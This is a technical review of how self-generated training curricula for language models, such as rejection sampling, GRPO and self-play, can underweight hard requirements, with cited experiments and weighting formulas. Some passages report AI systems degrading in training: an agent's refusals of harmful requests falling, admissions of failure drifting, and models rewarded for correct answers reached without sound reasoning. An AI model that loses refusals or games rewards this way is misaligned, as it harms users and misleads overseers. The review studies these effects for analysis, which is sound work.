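# Do self-generated curricula neglect the hardest and most safety-relevant requirements?

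## How models make their own training material, and what it means to neglect a requirement

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting text that people have written. Developers then train it further to solve problems, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Human-written material for this later training is expensive and in some fields scarce, so much of the material now comes from the model, either as answers sorted by some check or as tasks it has written. A self-generated curriculum is training material whose content or weighting depends on what the model produces or succeeds at.

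An answer usually has to meet several requirements at once, such as being correct, following the right format, refusing a harmful request or admitting ignorance. A model that learns from its own successful answers may learn little about the requirements it seldom meets. It is not obvious whether this happens in practice, or whether safety and honesty suffer from it.

### Four families of methods

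In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each problem, a check discards the bad ones, and the developers train the model on the rest. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) describe the usual version, in which the model writes a fixed number of answers per problem, the check compares each answer with the known solution, and the process repeats with the fine-tuned model. They found that solutions to hard problems become scarce among the answers kept for training over successive rounds.

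Reinforcement learning from checked answers also uses the failures. The model produces a batch of complete attempts, or rollouts, for one prompt, and a checker gives each a reward, commonly 1 or 0. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, each rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below those of the others in the batch. The advantage sets the direction and size of the rollout's training update.

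Hindsight relabelling comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. In its simplest form, their method stores each attempt twice, once with the goal the robot was pursuing and once with the goal it actually reached, and counts the second copy as a success.

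In self-play, a model's opponents or tasks come from copies of the model, as in the programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements for language models: one model that sets and grades its own tasks, copies with unequal roles such as proposer and solver, and larger groups that compete or cooperate.

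In all these methods, the model's current success determines what it learns next. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that rejection sampling and GRPO are versions of the same loop: draw a prompt, sample answers, label them good or bad, and fine-tune. The two methods differ in how much weight they give each answer.

### Pass rates and weighting rules

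The pass rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by the current model meets a given requirement or solves a given task. It changes as the model changes, and developers can only estimate it by sampling. Small samples give coarse estimates. For example, when the pass rate is 5%, a sample of eight attempts will contain no successes about two-thirds of the time.

A weighting rule is a formula that sets how much each prompt, requirement or reward counts in training. Some rules are explicit, such as the one in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), where a proposer writes optimisation problems and a solver attempts each one eight times. The rule discards problems that the solver got right zero or eight times, then samples from the rest with weights of 0.2 for easy, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for hard (one or two successes). It therefore favours hard problems but excludes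 the hardest, which the solver never got right.

Other rules sit inside the training algorithm. Davis and Recht show that the weights on individual answers determine what the training maximises, which is always some increasing function h(p) of the pass rate. The slope of h gives the value of a small improvement at each level of p:

| Method | h(p) | Slope | Slope at p = 0.05 | Slope at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
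| REINFORCE (each correct answer counts once) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, averaged within each prompt | close to log p | close to 1/p | about 20 | about 1.1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | about 4.6 | about 3.3 |

In theory, two standard methods, rejection sampling and GRPO, give more weight to progress on rarely solved prompts than to progress on easy ones, but the slopes calculated for them assume plenty of samples. With eight attempts at a pass rate of 5%, only a third of the batches contain any correct answer. Pooling every correct answer into one training set, as in the loop that Ding and colleagues describe, also favors easy problems. Eight attempts yield on average 7.2 examples from a problem with a pass rate of 90% and 0.4 from a problem with a pass rate of 5%. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives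 a related result for reinforcement learning, that the learning signal is strongest at intermediate pass rates and disappears at 0 and 1.

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. A flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, would put all its probability on correct answers under any of these rules. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the weights may still matter during training.

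### What counts as neglect, and how it comes about

Training neglects a requirement when it gives that requirement less weight than its importance warrants, and performance on it improves less than it could have or gets worse as a result. Importance here is a human judgement about how much harm a failure would do, which pass rates don't measure. The definition includes the effect on performance because low weight is sometimes harmless. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports on a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Leaving out the hardest problems helped the model, which solved 29.0% of Level 4 problems when trained on only the three easier levels and 12.5% when trained on all five.

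A model can come to neglect a requirement in four ways. It may never meet the requirement, and so never be rewarded for doing so. Relabelling may remove the requirement. The model may pursue an easier reward instead. Or the training tasks may not include the requirement.

The never-met route is clearest in GRPO. When every rollout for a prompt fails, the rewards are all the same, every advantage is zero, and the prompt produces no update. This is a zero-variance group. Davis and Recht put the general point bluntly: if neither the model nor the engineer can generate correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will help. But the individual requirements need not be impossible for the reward to dry up. Suppose an answer must meet five independent requirements, and the model meets four of them 90% of the time and the fifth 5% of the time. The chance of meeting all five is

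0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3%. Some developers do reward only complete success. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, includes a stage of instruction-following training that gives a positive reward only when the response satisfies every item on a list. Under such a reward, roughly three-quarters of groups of eight rollouts in the example would contain no success. About a third of the answers that do meet the difficult fifth requirement would miss one of the other four, and earn nothing for it.

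The same multiplication applies to current models. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, tested models on 75 professional tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts at the data company Surge AI. As of June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. If criteria were independent, a model that met each one almost 96% of the time would meet all the criteria in a 20-criterion task about 40% of the time.

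Treating requirements as independent is a simplification, and Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured the error it causes in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models up to ten compatible instructions at once. When they predicted joint success on ten instructions by multiplying the success rates for each instruction on its own, they were off by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying the rates measured with all ten present was off by only 2. The product rule therefore works, but a requirement's pass rate depends on the other requirements given with it. In their coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, kept lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, and 2% of the time alongside five others.

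Relabelling can remove a requirement from a training example even though the original task contained it. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies relabelling to instructions. When a response misses some of an instruction's constraints, the method deletes those constraints and rewards the response as a full success on the rest. The original instruction stays in the training data with its original reward, so the requirement is not lost entirely, but the copy rewarded as a full success omits it.

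Crowding out happens when developers average over requirements to avoid the sparse rewards of the all-or-nothing approach. In the example with five requirements, an answer that misses only one scores 0.8 whether it misses the hard fifth requirement or one of the four easy ones, so the reward doesn't favour meeting the hard one. An answer that meets the fifth and only two others scores 0.6, which is lower than an answer that meets just the four easy ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that such averages can lead a model to neglect particular constraints. Mehta and colleagues see the same averaging as a strength, because a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria then scores higher than one that meets 15, and the model can learn from partial success before it ever meets all 30.

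The remaining route is that a behaviour training does not reward may drift in either direction, whatever its difficulty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to say when its attempt at an arithmetic puzzle had failed. They then trained it on the puzzle 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The final solve rate was between 34% and 49% in every run, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten runs finished above the starting model's admission rate of 68% and ten below. A control experiment with the phrase "Thanks for the question" supports this reading. When no rule governed the phrase, it appeared in between 0% and 90% of responses by the end of training. When a marker in the prompt required or ruled out the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

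Self-play can also leave out tasks because the model decides what to ask. Yu and colleagues argue that task-writing models favour clean, familiar tasks and pass over rare and demanding ones. Their experiment addresses only the variety of tasks. Without examples, the most varied of the models they tested wrote 1,000 queries that were equivalent to about 12 distinct kinds on a standard diversity measure. Prompting that drew on a whole collection of example tasks raised the figure to 29.

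### Hard requirements and safety-relevant requirements

A requirement is hard when the model's pass rate on it is low, and safety-relevant when failing it could cause harm or hide a failure from the people in charge. An olympiad problem is hard but, for most purposes, harmless to get wrong. Refusing to write malware is safety-relevant, though it may be easy for a well-trained model. Refusals can still become less frequent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated a memory of strategies from ordinary programming work, with no change to the underlying model.

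This distinction affects which remedy will work. Giving extra weight to rarely solved prompts might help with olympiad problems, but it would do nothing for harmful requests that the model already refuses 99.4% of the time. Under a rule that discards prompts the model handles correctly in all eight attempts, such a request would drop out of training about 95% of the time, because the model appears to have mastered it. If the training set contains no harmful requests to begin with, reweighting its contents cannot bring refusals back.

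### The case for starting with what is achievable

Many researchers expect that a curriculum that begins with what the model can already do may reach the hard requirements sooner than training on them directly would. In an early demonstration by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a program had to flip a row of bits to match a target, a toy task. Ordinary training failed beyond 13 bits, while the same algorithm with hindsight relabelling managed up to 50. The goals it practised shifted from simple to difficult on their own.

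Language models show similar effects. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model that trained first on logic puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five averaged 44.8%, against 41.2% when the puzzles came in mixed order and 31.0% before training. *PRISM* (2026) followed programming problems that a model had failed 16 times out of 16, and its pass rate on them rose steadily during reinforcement learning on a mixture of difficulties. (Sixteen failures do not prove a pass rate of zero; at 5% they would occur 44% of the time.)

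*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, mathematics problems that a small model had failed 128 times out of 128. Direct training on these problems achieved little. When one copy of the model wrote practice problems for another, first-attempt success on held-out problems from the same hard set rose fourfold. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds theoretical support. It proves that a model which uses its own performance to choose its training prompts can need exponentially fewer worked examples than one that does not, because the teaching goes to the prompts where the model struggles.

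*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) explains that easier problems might help because a deduction from ten premises contains a deduction from the first nine, so a model that can do the smaller one needs only one more step. This is a reason for optimism about requirements with the same nested structure. The easier steps towards admitting a failed attempt are less clear, since solving puzzles gives no practice at this. The experiment by Sundaram and colleagues also depended on a target that people had chosen, since the copy that wrote the practice problems was rewarded only when the other copy improved on the hard ones.

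## Rejection sampling on mathematics problems

Mathematics is convenient for studying rejection sampling because a program can check each answer against a known result. In each round, the model writes k answers, with its reasoning, to every problem in a training set, and the developers fine-tune the model on those that reach the right result. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaSTaR* that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models from 2025, both included such a stage in training.

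### What eight attempts leave behind

Hard problems contribute less training data in this loop because the model solves them less often. With k = 8, a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 yields 7.2 kept answers on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.02 yields 0.16. The easy problem therefore contributes 45 times as many answers to training on average, although the model attempts both equally often. In 85% of rounds (0.98⁸), the hard problem contributes none.

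Real training sets contain both very easy and very hard problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, almost always solved about 40% of the problems in the DeepMath collection and almost never solved about 18%. If those groups had pass rates of 0.98 and 0.02, and the remaining problems had a pass rate of 0.5, the hardest 18% would supply only 0.6% of the kept answers.

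Raising k for every problem improves coverage, the share of problems with at least one kept answer, but doesn't change the imbalance between easy and hard problems. At k = 128, the hard problem has a 92% chance of at least one kept answer, up from 15%. The easy problem yields about 115 kept answers and the hard one 2.6, which is still a ratio of 45 to one.

### Tail narrowing

Ding and colleagues call the growing scarcity of answers to hard problems "tail narrowing". They ran the loop on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are weak by the standards of 2026, and tested them on six datasets. The training problems came from three of these: GSM8K (school word problems), AQuA (algebra word problems) and the harder MATH.

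The models' kept answers came more often from the easier levels of MATH than the human-written solutions in the original data did. They were also shorter, and Llama3-8B assigned higher probabilities to their wording. On GSM8K, three of the four models did worse with one or two attempts per problem than after a single round of fine-tuning on the human solutions. With more attempts the models improved, mostly in the first round, and stopped improving after the third. The losses at one or two attempts are weak evidence of imbalance, because keeping only the correct answers from a single attempt also makes the training set smaller than the original.

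Ding and colleagues also tested whether the missing problems mattered. Whenever a problem had no correct answer after k attempts, they added its reference solution to the training data. Accuracy rose across the models and values of k, and the losses at one or two attempts became smaller. This shows that the model could learn from the unsolved problems, but the gain can't be attributed to balance alone, because the added solutions also contained human reasoning that the model had failed to find.

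Their remedy, guided self-improvement, gives the model help on problems that it solves less than half the time. They tried four kinds of help:

- the correct final answer
- the full reference solution
- comments on a failed attempt from a larger model
- the opening steps of the reference solution, with more steps after each failure

The last worked best on average. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the three datasets that supplied training problems.

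| Model | Human solutions only | Plain loop, k = 8 | Up to 128 unaided attempts at hard problems | Guided by opening steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |

Guidance also required relatively little sampling. For Llama3-8B, it used 0.32 million sampled answers, compared with 0.24 million for the plain loop and 1.26 million for the unaided attempts.

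The same model shows how an average can hide a loss on harder problems. The plain loop raised its GSM8K score from 57.5% to 59.1% but lowered its MATH score from 15.0% to 11.7%. Guidance brought the MATH score back to 15.5%, barely above the 15.0% it had reached with human solutions. Each of the other three models either gained on both datasets or lost on both, so this split is not a general pattern.

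Coverage of the training problems was a poor guide to how much the model learned. Given the full reference solution, Llama3-8B produced correct answers to 99.8% of the problems, but its average accuracy after training was only 39.1%. Given the opening steps, it answered 90.2% correctly and reached 41.6%. One likely reason is that models shown the whole solution tended to skip steps, so their answers contained less reasoning to learn from. The method also needs a worked solution to each hard problem, which limits it to problems people have already solved.

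### Sampling until each problem has enough answers

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the bias a few months earlier, in *DART-Math*. They examined MetaMathQA, a widely used training set with answers from GPT-3.5. MATH has more problems at Level 5, the hardest, than at any other level. Yet Level 5 supplied only 10.5% of the new answers to MATH problems, and 51.1% of Level 5 problems had no new answer. The bias appears whenever developers sample every problem equally and keep only the correct answers, even when those answers are used to train other models, as GPT-3.5's were.

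Their correction, called Uniform, keeps sampling each problem until it has 40 correct answers. At a pass rate of 0.02 this takes 2,000 attempts on average, compared with 44 at a pass rate of 0.9. A variant, Prop2Diff, makes the target proportional to the share of attempts that fail, up to 192 correct answers for the hardest problems. Sampling stops at a maximum number of attempts if a problem hasn't reached its target. The approach relies on repeated attempts eventually producing correct answers, and in mathematics they often do. With enough attempts, DeepSeekMath models found a correct answer to more than 99% of the problems in a sample from the MATH test set.

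Tong and colleagues then trained several models on about 590,000 answers from each rule, and on the same number from equal sampling, so that only the balance between easy and hard problems differed. Llama3-8B solved 39.7% of MATH test problems after equal sampling, 45.3% after Uniform and 46.6% after Prop2Diff. On the easier GSM8K, it solved 81.7%, 82.5% and 81.1%, so favouring hard problems most strongly slightly reduced accuracy on easy ones. Llama3-70B and DeepSeekMath-7B, which were already better at mathematics, gained only about one point on average across six tests. Tong and colleagues suspect that such models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. If so, new problems would help more than new answers to old ones.

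The sampling took about 150 million attempts, or 160 days of computing on one A100 (a data-centre chip), though other developers can reuse the resulting datasets. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) allocates attempts more selectively, with 2 per problem in a first pass, 10 in a second and 100 in a third, each pass concentrating on harder problems.

A single answer per hard problem was not enough. When Tong and colleagues guaranteed every problem at least one answer under equal sampling, MATH scores hardly changed. One answer per easy problem helped much more, raising GSM8K scores by about 8 points when the training set was small. Ding and colleagues did see a gain from adding one reference solution per unsolved problem, but they measured it on GSM8K, and people had written the solutions.

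### Later evidence

Koh and colleagues found the same imbalance in 2025 on a set of science questions. Over ten rounds, the hard questions entered training once or twice and the easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance tended to persist. Across six datasets, 72% of the examples in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later. Xue, Zhu and colleagues describe the same shortage of hard problems in *DAST* (2025), when Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K and MATH.

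Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with Ding's, repeated the study on mathematics problems with images. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, they report that problems the model always solved took up a growing share of the training data over five rounds, while those it solved one time in four took up a shrinking share. This could simply reflect progress, since problems move from the second group to the first as the model masters them. More worryingly, the average answer at the hardest of five difficulty levels shrank by 56.5%, to 136 tokens (word fragments), and became shorter than the answers to easy problems. Some of the kept answers gave a result with no reasoning.

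Guo and colleagues tried a crude fix, repeating the few correct answers to hard problems until every problem with at least one correct answer appeared equally often. With 16 attempts per problem, this raised average accuracy from 41.4% to 42.3% for one model and from 49.6% to 51.9% for another. Capping the number of answers per problem helped the first model but hurt the second.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*. They analyse a version of the loop that makes up to m attempts at each problem and keeps only the first correct answer. With high probability, accuracy after one round is at least

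1 − (Z/α) × √(C/n),

where n is the number of kept answers, Z is the average chance that a problem yields one, α is the lowest such chance for any problem, and C depends on how many candidate models training could produce and on the confidence required. The ratio Z/α measures how far the hardest problem lags behind the average. If half the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half 0.02, the ratio is 23 with one attempt, 3.9 with eight and 1.04 with 128. Because this version keeps at most one answer per problem, extra attempts do improve the balance here.

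The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a high ratio need not mean poor accuracy. In practice, though, more attempts helped, with Qwen3-8B gaining 3.2 percentage points over three rounds on GSM8K with one attempt per question and 5.3 with sixteen. Rejection sampling worked best on problems that were moderately difficult for the model. Llama-3.2-1B went from 3.0% to 2.7% on GSM8K but from 18.9% to 36.1% on a set of easier problems, while Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the easier set.

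### When extra weight on hard problems backfires

Hard problems tend to produce worse training data, because the program checks only the final result. If 1% of attempts at any problem reach the right result through faulty reasoning, then about one in 90 kept answers has faulty reasoning when the pass rate is 0.9, and one in two when it is 0.02. Koh and colleagues looked for this effect by having GPT-4o judge the reasoning in samples of kept answers. Favouring hard examples raised the rate of flawed reasoning by 9% on average.

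It also lowered average accuracy over their six datasets, from 75.9% to 68.3%. Nearly all of that drop came from one dataset of questions about cause and effect, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. Accuracy on each of the other five changed by less than two points. Their final method, which averaged 77.8%, lets easier examples back in while the model is weak and phases them out as it improves. Xue and colleagues likewise found that an even mixture of difficulty levels beat one weighted towards hard problems.

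*On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against hard examples, using ordinary instructions. A model wrote five answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored them, and training made the best answer more probable relative to the worst. Each prompt contributes one such pair even if its best answer is poor, so hard prompts keep their full weight, unlike in rejection sampling. Xiao and colleagues called a prompt difficult if the average score of ten sampled answers was low.

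They trained models on the hardest quarter of the prompts, and separately on an equal number of the others. They then measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of a reference model, correcting for length. Tulu-3-8B-SFT started at 18.1% and reached 24.2% with the hard prompts and 29.5% with the others. Mistral-7B reached 26.0% and 28.6%. Both models still learned from the hard prompts, but less than from the others. For the more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were almost equal, at 34.3% and 34.8%. That model is no larger than Tulu, so its advantage came from earlier training, not size. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), however, compared models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones benefited from a higher proportion of difficult examples.

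Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's score from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing 30% at random lowered it slightly. Xiao and colleagues also tried to improve the answers to the hard prompts, either by choosing the best of 20 samples or by using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, but neither method clearly beat ordinary training on the full set. They conclude that the model's capacity sets the limit. Alternatively, some of the low-scoring prompts may not have been hard, and the reward model may have undervalued good answers to them.

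These results favour restoring the balance between easy and hard items over giving the hardest much more weight. They also favour measuring difficulty again as the model improves, and checking the reasoning in rare successes before repeating them. If an important requirement occurs mainly in the hardest 30% of prompts, pruning those prompts could raise the average score even though the model gets no practice at that requirement.

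None of these experiments measures safety. Most score mathematics, a few add science or common-sense questions, and Xiao and colleagues score the general quality of answers. The same imbalance in kept answers would arise for safety requirements only if the training set included prompts that call for them and the check rewarded meeting them. The loop would then keep many examples of a refusal that the model already gives reliably, and few of an admission of ignorance that it makes 2% of the time. The mathematics sets meet neither condition, because they contain no harmful requests, every problem has a known answer, and the program discards "I don't know" along with the wrong results.

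## Reinforcement learning on problems the model never solves

GRPO compares the rollouts for a prompt with each other, so one success among seven failures can have a large effect. If the model never solves a problem, there is no success to compare with the failures.

### How GRPO scores a group

For a prompt with G rollouts, each with a reward r of 1 or 0, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

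where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

With right-or-wrong rewards, m is the share of correct rollouts, p̂, and s is √(p̂(1−p̂)). A correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−p̂)/p̂), and a wrong one has −√(p̂/(1−p̂)). If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If seven of the eight are correct, the wrong one gets −2.65.

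If rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1−p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group, which produces no update, is the sum,

p^G + (1−p)^G.

With 8 rollouts per problem (G = 8), the chance that all of them get the same reward is 0.8% at a pass rate of 0.5 and 85% at a pass rate of 0.02. Larger groups reduce this chance slowly. At a pass rate of 0.02, it is still 72% with 16 rollouts and 52% with 32. At a pass rate of 0, it is 100% for any group size.

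### The weight on hard prompts

The same formula determines how strongly each prompt pushes on the model. Let g₁ be the average gradient of the correct rollouts, meaning the change to the model's parameters that would make them more probable, and let g₀ be the same for the wrong ones. Correct rollouts make up a share p̂ of the group, so they contribute p̂ × √((1−p̂)/p̂) × g₁, which simplifies to √(p̂(1−p̂)) × g₁. The wrong ones contribute the same amount of g₀ with a minus sign. The update from the prompt is therefore

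√(p̂(1−p̂)) × (g₁ − g₀).

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by s, which makes the weight p̂(1−p̂). *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives both results. Both weights are largest at a pass rate of one half and fall to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.02, GRPO's weight is 28% of its maximum, and without the division it is 8%. The shortfall is larger with only eight rollouts, because most groups at p = 0.02 contain no success. GRPO's weight then averages 0.05, compared with 0.46 at p = 0.5.

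This is consistent with the slopes given earlier, which favour rarely solved prompts under GRPO. The slope, 1/√(p(1−p)), is the value of a small rise in the pass rate p, and it is high when p is low. But the gradient of the pass rate itself is p(1−p) × (g₁ − g₀), so an update of a given size raises a low pass rate only slightly. The product of the two is √(p(1−p)) × (g₁ − g₀), so the high slope only partly offsets the small gradient on hard prompts.

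### What all-wrong groups cost

Zero-variance groups are common in practice. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 competition problems eight times each. It failed every time on 34.3% of them and succeeded every time on 17.1%. When it trained on randomly chosen problems, 62% of groups had zero variance with four rollouts per prompt, 48% with eight and 31% with 32. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on MATH in which 58.8% of groups had zero variance. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. They didn't separate all-right from all-wrong groups, so some of the rise may reflect problems the model had mastered.

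Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, examined the link between all-wrong groups and performance. They trained a model with a plain version of GRPO and a stronger one. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of problems with no correct rollout and the test score relative to the better of the two versions. These measures had a strong correlation of −0.86, but this doesn't show that all-wrong groups cause poor performance. A better model solves more problems, so it would have fewer all-wrong groups whatever had made it better.

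Koyluoglu's results count against a simple causal reading, because removing uninformative groups evidently doesn't guarantee a better model. Across ten ways of dividing up the training batch, the share of zero-variance groups that a selection method removed had no correlation with the accuracy it gained. With only ten points, the uncertainty in that correlation is wide (−0.63 to +0.63), and the measure also includes groups in which every answer was right.

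*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides a more direct test. It sampled 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then trained only on 190 MATH problems for which all 512 were right or all 512 were wrong. The advantages vanished, leaving mostly the KL penalty, a term in many versions of GRPO that holds the model close to its starting point. The test confirms the mechanism, but it can't show how much the model would have gained from solving the problems. A problem the model failed 512 times could also still have a pass rate of up to about 0.6%.

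The same experimenters found that occasional success on a hard problem can make a model worse. They trained the model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each of three difficulty levels. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. The hard problems, which it had initially failed in all eight attempts, had erratic effects, and some left it less accurate than before. In one case, the model was rewarded for answering "40" to a geometry problem without any reasoning.

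Another problem asked how much a man had spent on pills over 14 days. The answer key gave $41, the cost for a single day, instead of the correct total of $574. The problem looked hard because the checker marked the right answer wrong, and a model could earn a reward only by misreading the question. GRPO makes such accidental successes more harmful, because a lone success in a group gets the largest advantage a correct rollout can have.

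### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced what has become a standard remedy. It keeps a prompt only if

0 < number of correct rollouts < G,

and it continues to sample new prompts until the batch is full. The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 rollouts per prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and adding the filter raised it to 50%. Because they added the changes one after another, the last eight points show what the filter contributed on top of the others.

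Even with 16 rollouts, DAPO's filter keeps a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 only 28% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. GRPO already has this bias, though, because the groups that DAPO discards would have produced no update. Replacing them with useful groups strengthens each update but barely changes the balance between hard and medium prompts.

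Extra attempts at the hard prompts can change that balance. AERO, a method from Zhang, Han and colleagues, starts with eight rollouts per problem, then gives any problem with no correct answers two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. This increased the proportion of problems with at least one success by 26%. Across three small models, AERO used about 48% less computation than GRPO and performed as well or slightly better. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds a different step to DAPO, which enlarges the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts once sampling has found them.

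Removing a prompt from training has a lasting effect that skipping its group for one round does not. Koyluoglu describes a training recipe, POLARIS, that removes problems at the end of each stage if the model solves them more than 90% of the time. If the model later began to fail one of these problems, the recipe would have no way to correct it. Had the prompt stayed in training, a single failure among eight rollouts would have had an advantage of −2.65. This matters for requirements such as refusing harmful requests, which a model may come to meet less often.

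### Changing how much each prompt counts

Other corrections change the weight itself. Heckel and colleagues propose three asymmetric rules, called Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R, which give hard prompts at least as much weight as medium ones. Another family of methods maximises the probability of at least one success in k tries, 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the probability of success on a single try. *Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines several such objectives in a method called MMPO, which in effect minimises the expected number of attempts before the first success, up to a limit.

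The table gives the weight that multiplies g₁ − g₀ under each rule, assuming many rollouts. The weight's overall scale depends on the learning rate, so the table compares the weight at p = 0.02 with the weight at p = 0.5.

| Rule | Weight on the prompt | Weight at p = 0.02 relative to p = 0.5 | Effect when every rollout fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 0.28 | none |
| GRPO without division by s | p(1−p) | 0.08 | none |
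| Plateau-R | ½ below p = 0.5, then as GRPO | 1.0 | push away from the wrong answers |
| Sqrt-R | √(1−p) | 1.4 | push away from the wrong answers |
| Linear-R | 1−p | 2.0 | push away from the wrong answers |
| At least one success in 8 | 8p(1−p)⁸ | 8.7 | none |
| MMPO, limit of 8 | p(1−p) × [1 + 2(1−p) + … + 8(1−p)⁷] | 0.66 | none |

Heckel and colleagues found that asymmetric weights helped when the model's initial accuracy was very low. On arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B started at about 2.5% and reached about 80% with the asymmetric rules, compared with about 74% with GRPO. On GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3%, Plateau-R did slightly better than GRPO. When they started with models that other developers had already trained to reason, with initial accuracy of 30% to 40%, all the rules reached about the same accuracy. They checked the pass rates in one of those runs and found few prompts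 that the model solved only rarely, so the extra weight rarely applied.

A fourth rule, which gives every prompt equal weight, did no better than GRPO on the arithmetic puzzles. Like Plateau-R, it weights hard and medium prompts equally, but it doesn't reduce the weight on easy ones. This suggests that part of Plateau-R's benefit came from giving less weight to prompts the model had nearly mastered.

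Their theory may explain the split. For a fixed total amount of weighting, GRPO's rule raises a pass rate to a target in the fewest updates, while Sqrt-R does so in the fewest rollouts. The number of rollouts matters more when successes are rare.

The asymmetric rules also produce an update when every rollout fails. Under Linear-R, each wrong answer then has an advantage of −1, so training makes all of them less probable. This update contains no information about what a right answer looks like, and the probability it removes could go to other wrong answers. On the arithmetic puzzles, turning off these updates lowered performance. On GSM8K, Heckel and colleagues had to turn them off for the first 50 to 100 steps, because all-wrong groups were so common that they dominated training. AERO treats unsolved problems similarly. It estimates the pass rate after c successes in n attempts as (c+1)/(n+2),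 so eight failures count as a pass rate of 10%, and each wrong answer's reward is below that estimated average.

Rewarding at least one success in k tries shifts the most weight towards hard prompts, but it nearly stops rewarding reliability. With k = 8, a small increase in a pass rate of 50% is worth one-sixteenth as much as when training maximises the average pass rate. That may suit a mathematician who can check eight attempts and keep the best, but it would be a poor objective for refusing harmful requests, where a single failure can cause harm. MMPO avoids this extreme because it includes the ordinary pass rate as one of its terms. Zhang, Xie and colleagues report that it outperforms competing methods on five mathematics benchmarks.

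*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight of each difficulty level during training. It sorts prompts into levels by how many of eight rollouts were correct, from one to seven. Each level has a learnable weight w, and training minimises the sum of wL − ln w, where L is the level's contribution to the training loss. The minimum is at w = 1/L, so every level ends up contributing about equally. Prompts with zero or eight correct rollouts still get no weight.

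| Model | GRPO | DAPO | DARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
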